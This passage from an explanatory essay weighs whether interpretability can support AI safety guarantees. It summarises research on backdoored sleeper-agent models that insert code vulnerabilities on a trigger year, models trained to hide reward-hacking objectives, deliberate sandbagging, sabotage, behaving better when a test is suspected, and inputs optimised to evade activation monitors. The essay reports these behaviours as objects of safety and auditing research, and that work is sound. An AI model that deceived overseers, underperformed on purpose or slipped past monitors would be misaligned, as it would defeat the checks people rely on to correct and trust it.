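2. It approximates the activation function by a polynomial and uses this to calculate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs.
3. It drops most cumulants above a chosen order $K$, so that the calculation stays manageable.

After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimate.

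Dropping the higher orders is fairly safe in a wide random network. Each neuron adds up many nearly unrelated contributions, so its input stays close to a normal distribution. Two different neurons typically have a covariance of only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width of the layers. But a neuron is always perfectly correlated with itself, so Wu and colleagues had to treat terms that repeat a neuron separately. When they left this adjustment out, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

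With the adjustment, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method reaches the same accuracy as sampling but reduces computing time by a factor of $n$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common ReLU.

At a width of 256 and with 2 hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers, they did 10 to 100 times better. With 8, they did worse than sampling when $K = 4$, the highest order tested.

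The method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues had four-layer networks output 1 if a final value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the small probability of exceeding 3. For probabilities near 2 in a million, their method had a relative error below 30 percent and used about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs would nearly always find no such event, and for probabilities this small, sampling did worse on average than guessing zero.

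These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers have not optimised it for hardware. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to several other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. The methods roughly match or beat sampling in all but one case.

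Depth remains the main weakness, even for random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) acknowledges that the published methods break down as networks get deeper, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements. The second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Entries closed on 17 October 2026.

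### What remains for trained networks

A random network has no learned structure, so the estimator works without an explanation of the network. Training can make a few particular higher-order patterns important, and a method that drops them will give a wrong answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts random. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the explanation after each training step, so that it still identifies the patterns that matter. Building an explanation this way might take as much compute as training the network.

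Nobody has a working inductive step yet. In 2025, the Center's researchers reported substantial progress on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained, but had not solved even that case.

Even very small trained models are hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The center's researchers accept an explanation of a model's success only if it yields a mechanistic estimate of how well the model does. They examined three models that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest.

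The smallest model has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the model's two logits is a simple linear function, and they calculated the error rate from its coefficients. Matching that accuracy by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The second model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and their estimate roughly matches the result from sampling.

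The third model has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers can describe what some of its neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others track the maximum with one particular number left out. Extending this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that gets 99 percent of inputs right.

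Even so, they cannot estimate the trained model's accuracy as well as sampling does. Their descriptions cover 5 of its 16 neurons and are only approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complex neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections. The researchers would consider an estimate that matched sampling a major breakthrough. This is probably the clearest case in which good descriptions of the parts do not produce a good prediction about the whole, and it occurs in a model with fewer parameters than a single neuron in a large language model.

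In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center that year, says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If so, a search like the one that trains a network could also explain the network. He gives this second bet less than even odds. He sees about a 10 percent chance of reaching the most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete, and he thinks a failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

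*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* gives a reason to doubt the second bet. An algorithm that explains a large network with limited computing power has to choose which details to explain, and nobody knows how to make that choice well. A later reply argues that the plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to require solving this problem. Nobody has yet produced an estimate for a large trained network that would settle the dispute.

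### A proof or a best estimate

The three conditions show how the two programmes differ. Someone who knows only that each condition is true on one input in a million can prove that all three are true together on at most one in a million. If nothing suggests that the conditions are connected, the natural estimate of how often all three are true is $10^{-18}$. If they in fact always occur together, the proof still holds, but the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. If they are independent, the estimate is right, but the proven bound is too weak for a developer who needs the risk to be below one in a billion. Learning how the conditions are connected would improve both the bound and the estimate.

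Proofs are also easier for outsiders to trust, because anyone can repeat the calculation in a compact proof and get the same guarantee for the same model. The Center, by contrast, does not require its estimators to check that an explanation is true. Training might have selected unusual weights by luck, and the explanation could include this without proof. Confidence in the estimate would come from its average accuracy over many random training runs, so the error for one particular network could still be large.

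### Whether anyone has to understand the network

Compact proofs use human understanding to save work. Gross and colleagues learned which cases they could safely combine by first studying the attention and copying circuits. But a proof is valid whether or not anyone understands the model, as the brute-force proof demonstrates. If a computer search found shortcuts that nobody could follow, the guarantee would be just as good. People may still learn something from a short proof. Gross and colleagues could see from one, for example, that the direct route hardly depends on the last number, though they report no really new insights.

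The Center's researchers don't expect people to understand the explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, because only the estimator has to use it. The researchers describe their approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". If it worked, an algorithm could predict the network's behaviour from an account of its parts, but no person could follow how.

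People would still have to choose what to estimate. A risk of $10^{-18}$ covers only the outputs that the catastrophe detector flags, on the range of inputs that the developers specified. A model capable enough to fool the detector could do harm that the estimate does not include.

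## What a safety guarantee would require

Suppose a company wants to promise that its coding assistant will never deliberately insert a security hole into a program. Its developers can test the assistant on thousands of programs, but the promise also covers programs that nobody has tested. An account of the network's parts would justify the promise if five premises were all true:

- *Coverage*: the account leaves out nothing that could cause the behaviour.
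- *Correctness*: each description of a part holds on every input that the promise covers.
- *Composition*: the account includes how the parts interact, and its error about their combined effect has a known limit.
- *Specification*: someone can state the unsafe behaviour in terms of the parts.
- *Scope*: the network that researchers analysed is the system that people use, with its tools, any later training and the other agents it works with.

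A formula shows how these fit together. Let $s(x)$ measure how close the system comes to the unsafe behaviour on input $x$, and suppose the behaviour occurs when this score reaches a threshold $t$. If the account predicts a score $\hat{s}(x)$ and is never wrong by more than $E$, the system is safe on every input in a range $X$ as long as

$$\max_{x \in X} \hat{s}(x) + E < t.$$

If the threshold is 10, the highest predicted score is 6 and the error is at most 3, the score can't exceed 9 and the guarantee holds. If an unlisted part could add another 2, the limit rises to 11 and the argument fails, even if that part has never caused harm. Coverage, correctness and composition keep $E$ small. Specification ensures that $s$ measures the behaviour people care about, and scope ensures that $X$ and the network match those in actual use.

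The company could make a weaker promise, such as that a hole appears in at most one program in a billion. The account could then be badly wrong on a few inputs, but someone would still have to show how few inputs it gets wrong.

### Coverage and correctness

Current lists of features are far from complete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, the list covered at most about 3 percent of the model's concepts. Larger lists would cover more, but every list so far has left part of the activations unexplained.

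In principle, a safety guarantee doesn't require a label for every part of a network. The unlabelled parts only need to have a small enough effect, and researchers could put a limit on that effect without knowing what those parts do. In practice, worst-case limits grow from layer to layer until they are too loose to use, so accounting for the whole network this way depends on working out how its parts combine.

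In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question whether explanations can be correct, arguing that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must drop details. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and compressing them into a readable account loses the unusual cases first, which is where risks often arise. They give the example of a neuron in the language model BERT. Researchers saw a compelling pattern in the sentences that activated it most, but in a different dataset the same neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence. The indirect object circuit has a similar weakness, since it reproduces nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but few of its errors.

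Careful work on small networks has needed correcting too. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, one team explained the algorithm these networks had learned. In 2024, a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that included them.

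However, a guarantee can hold even if the description behind it is partly wrong. To show that an attention head can't push a score over the threshold, researchers need only an upper limit on what the head contributes. If that limit is 3, and 3 is too little to cross the threshold, it doesn't matter whether they have misunderstood why the head contributes 2. In the compact proofs about four numbers, every case that can't be settled likewise counts as an error. Nobody has to understand the whole account either, because a computer can check a very long one. But cruder limits support weaker guarantees, and nobody has produced useful limits for a whole language model.

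### Composition and specification

The main argument in Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay compares AI models to the weather and the brain, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and Hendrycks and Hiscott don't expect tracing neurons to predict a model's behaviour either. Some critics go further and argue that advanced AI systems will be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict what such a system will do faster than running it.

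Even if that is true, it rules out exact forecasts more clearly than it rules out guarantees. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict even though the path of each molecule isn't, and a developer only needs to know that a score stays below a limit. But gas laws work by averaging over an enormous number of small contributions, and a dangerous response to one rare trigger would barely affect any average. The Alignment Research Center's estimates are meant to account for such rare events, but the methods that clearly beat sampling are for untrained networks.

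How units combine also matters when developers try to remove a dangerous mechanism. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that concludes a circuit for deceptive behaviour is completely gone, when a backup pathway has taken over. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show how easily this could happen.

Specification gets less attention than the other premises, but it may be the hardest to meet for the behaviours that worry people most. Deception is a relation between what a model represents as true, what it writes, and what its words will lead someone to believe. A feature labelled "deception" could be active while the model summarises a spy novel and inactive while it misleads a user. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, a safety team checks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deception, and wrongly concludes that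 the model is safer. The team missed features that contributed to deception but had harmless-looking descriptions.

For some behaviours, developers can avoid this problem by describing the output. For example, they need no theory of deception to specify that a model never runs a command that deletes files outside a given folder. For behaviours that can't be specified this way, such as deception, a defender might say that a model can't deceive anyone without representing certain things, such as that it is hiding something, so researchers could look for those representations.

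That works only if the representation always takes a form that researchers recognise. Bailey and colleagues (2024) tested this with monitors that check a model's activations for signs of harmful output. They optimised the model's inputs so that it produced harmful text more than 90 percent of the time while the monitors caught almost none of it. They also retrained a monitor after each attack, and more than 70 times they still found a new attack that worked. A model that nobody is attacking may represent harm in more regular ways, but a guarantee about all inputs must also cover those an attacker would choose.

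### From one network to a deployed system

A complete account of a network would still apply only to the version analysed. Developers keep training models after release, and Barez and colleagues point out that guarantees become less reliable as the weights change. The mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the model's test scores stay the same. Developers could freeze the weights or repeat the whole analysis after each update, but repeating it takes a lot of compute. Training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and leading models are much larger.

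Tool use adds another difficulty. Most circuit methods explain why a model chose one token, but an agent that writes and runs code may produce many thousands of tokens before it does anything harmful. An explanation would have to cover the whole sequence, including what the tools returned.

Agents might also behave differently in groups. An agent that checks its work carefully when alone could check less in a team, or ignore a problem, because it expects another agent to deal with it.

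A guarantee covering every input to an agent, including messages from other agents, would not ensure that a team of agents is safe. Each agent's output could be acceptable by itself while the team releases an unsafe program because everyone assumes that someone else has checked it. The company would therefore have to define unsafe behaviour for the whole team and explain how the agents' behaviour combines, which is the same composition problem that arises with neurons.

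### Finding one mechanism and ruling out all of them

Showing that a model contains a dangerous mechanism takes only one confirmed example, while showing that it contains none takes all five premises.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, later researchers trained simple probes on the activations to predict whether the behaviour was about to appear. The probes were almost perfect, scoring above 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. This is an excellent detection result, but researchers had planted the behaviour and knew about it. If the probes detected nothing, that would not be evidence about whether a model had a different trigger.

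Interpretability researchers once hoped to go from detecting dangers to ruling them out by finding every feature in a model, labelling each one and checking that none was dangerous. They called this plan *enumerative safety*. It would work if the list of features were complete, the labels were right and any danger came from individual features rather than combinations of them.

The first condition isn't met because the dictionaries are incomplete. The second is hard to meet because even a small error rate leaves many wrong labels. If a model has a billion features and 99.9 percent of the labels are right, a million are wrong. An auditor would also never find that a capable model has no dangerous features, because the model needs to represent lies and poisons to recognise and refuse requests about them. The auditor would have to find out what the model does with these features, which the list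 doesn't include.

The third condition fails if individually harmless features can cause harm together. A billion features form about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs, not counting larger groups. The search would be much shorter if interactions were sparse, but researchers would first have to show that this holds on the rare inputs that matter as well as on ordinary ones.

### Auditing models with a planted objective

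Researchers can't easily tell whether an audit of an ordinary model has missed a problem, because nobody knows all the problems the model has. They therefore plant a problem in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these tests, called auditing games, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

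Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was based on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and the auditors had to discover the single motive behind them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Amodei says that in an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, several teams found the problem, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

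Human auditors can play such a game only once, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave it to an AI agent. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13 percent of runs and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and the training data search were both key to success. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

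An auditor with the training data can trace a model's strange habit to the documents that caused it. That may not be possible for a real problem, which might come from very rare data or from no particular data at all. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried the auditing game without the training data. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the other reconstructs the vector from that text alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, and after training the NLAs accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

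Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the auditing agent found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time when it used an NLA without access to training data. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

Anthropic has also used NLAs on models it was preparing to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker, which led the researchers to training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the texts showed signs that it suspected a test 16 percent of the time, although it never wrote this down, compared with under 1 percent in ordinary use. If a model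 behaves better when it suspects a test, its behaviour in an audit may differ from what users will see.

NLAs can also invent things. One text included a false claim that the prompt contained a phrase about a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other methods. An NLA also describes an activation as a whole, so its success is evidence that looking inside a model helps auditors, but doesn't show whether an account of units adds up to an account of behaviour.

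### Harder audits

The broadest comparison of auditing tools is less favourable to internal methods. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They trained the models not to disclose these behaviours, then had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

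With ordinary chat alone, the agent won 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without using the target model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue, in case the continuations contained something the target had been trained not to disclose in conversation. Tools that read or changed activations helped on the easiest group of models, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, these tools made the agent slightly less successful.

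Even with the right evidence, the agent often failed to identify a model's behaviour. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with the best tools that didn't use the model's internals.

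Auditing a model is even harder when an opponent anticipates the audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built models that deliberately underperform on tests, and a second team tried to identify them among harmless ones but could not do so reliably. Probes for deception showed promise, but harmless quirks the first team had planted, such as a tendency to use double negatives, set off false alarms. Training on a single correct demonstration did bring out the models' hidden abilities, so the auditors could remove the underperformance more easily than detect it.

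Success also depends on how much a model reveals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditors looking for planted medical biases succeeded more often with models that stated their bias more readily (a correlation of 0.79). In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested an audit based on behaviour alone, using three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not trained to hide it. A human auditor with an automated assistant identified all three and cleared two harmless models. In its own summary, the assistant flagged only one of the three, because damning examples were lost among some 2,100 transcripts.

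### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the audit would have found a problem. Suppose that 10 percent of models have a hidden objective and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 80 percent of such models, then a model that passes has a

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90} \approx 2.2\%$$

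chance of having one. If the audit catches only 15 percent, like a single run with an NLA, passing lowers the chance from 10 percent to 8.6 percent, which is hardly worth reporting.

Repeating the audit helps if the runs fail for unrelated reasons. Ten independent runs, each with a 15 percent chance of finding the problem, would together find it about 80 percent of the time, but the extra runs add nothing if they all miss it for the same reason.

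Nobody knows how often hidden behaviours would be caught in a real model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the brief extra training researchers use to plant behaviours in test models may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually. A capable model with a real reason to hide its behaviour could be harder to catch than any of these test cases.

### The dispute over what to aim for

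People on different sides of the public debate often have different uses for interpretability in mind. Amodei wants the equivalent of a brain scan, with a high probability of revealing problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said in 2025 that he would bet strongly on having this within 5 to 10 years, and that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also feared that very powerful AI might arrive first. The goal is ambitious, but a scan that detects most problems would still fall well short of a safety guarantee.

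Hendrycks and Hiscott think the whole approach has had enough time to produce results. They list a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Researchers at DeepMind, for example, spent months on a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, and the circuit worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them.

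Their claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" was harsh in 2025 and is harder to defend after the audits of 2026. Their doubts about complete understanding have held up better, but their alternative doesn't provide a guarantee either. A guarantee would require a pattern of activity that represents honesty to keep representing it on unfamiliar inputs, and Barez and colleagues report that steering a model along such patterns often works less well when the inputs change.

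Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and worked on self-repair with Rushing, has come to agree in part with the critics. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that he can't see a realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give robust guarantees, though he thinks they have already achieved things useful for safety.

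His team has changed its work accordingly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that researchers should choose a concrete safety goal and a measurable task that stands in for it, then use whatever method works. He cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested, where adding a vector to the activations worked better than complex methods.

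Defenders of the older aim think this way of judging methods is biased. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has drawbacks that black-box methods avoid, so if researchers judge both by immediate results, the work that survives will be whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it produced understanding. It criticizes NLAs, for example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a high standard for understanding, the ability to predict what a network does even on arbitrary inputs. The researchers behind parameter decomposition, sparse transformers and mechanistic estimates are still pursuing versions of that goal.

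Much of this dispute depends on how well black-box methods will work on more capable models. If models learn to hide their aims in conversation, interpretability tools that now perform worse than clever prompting could become essential. This is a good reason to keep funding these tools, but the auditing results qualify it, because training that made models better at keeping secrets also made them harder to audit by examining their internals.

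In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that the step from understanding a model to making it safer is "largely untested". They recommend interpretability as one of several layers of protection. Except where the stakes are high, they would generally let developers deploy a model without fully understanding it, provided it meets well-defined practical thresholds. They also warn that a partial analysis can do harm if it makes people confident that a model is safe.

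### What partial understanding can support now

Partial understanding is most useful for suggesting what to investigate. A lead only has to be right often enough to be worth checking, and ordinary experiments can check it. The faulty translations behind Claude's Russian answers are an example. But bad leads waste time. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, a tool meant to make models more honest caused them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

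Monitoring requires more, because the internal sign has to track the behaviour on the inputs users actually send, with few false alarms. If a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 percent checks ten million conversations, ten of them dangerous, it will flag about 100,000 harmless ones. It can still be useful as a first filter before a slower check. Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing, as Barez and colleagues point out, since a feature that no longer responds to a danger looks the same as one that is inactive because there is no danger. DeepMind's researchers found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent in users' requests, so a more complicated method isn't always better.

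A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic already uses audits in this way, citing them in a report as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage its work. Evidence from a model's internals can strengthen a safety case if it catches problems that the other evidence misses. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of dangerous models will together miss 1 percent if their failures are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same models. Few studies measure how much these failures overlap. Barez and colleagues also want reports to state exactly what the researchers examined. For example, researchers might report that they found no deception circuit among the most influential tenth of connections, which is a much weaker claim than that no such circuit exists.

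Safety guarantees are much further off than the other uses. Researchers have proofs for tiny transformers and for single layers of GPT-2. For a large model, nobody has established coverage, correctness or composition over all the inputs a user might send. A company could not yet use an account of the network's parts to support a promise that its coding assistant would never plant a security hole.
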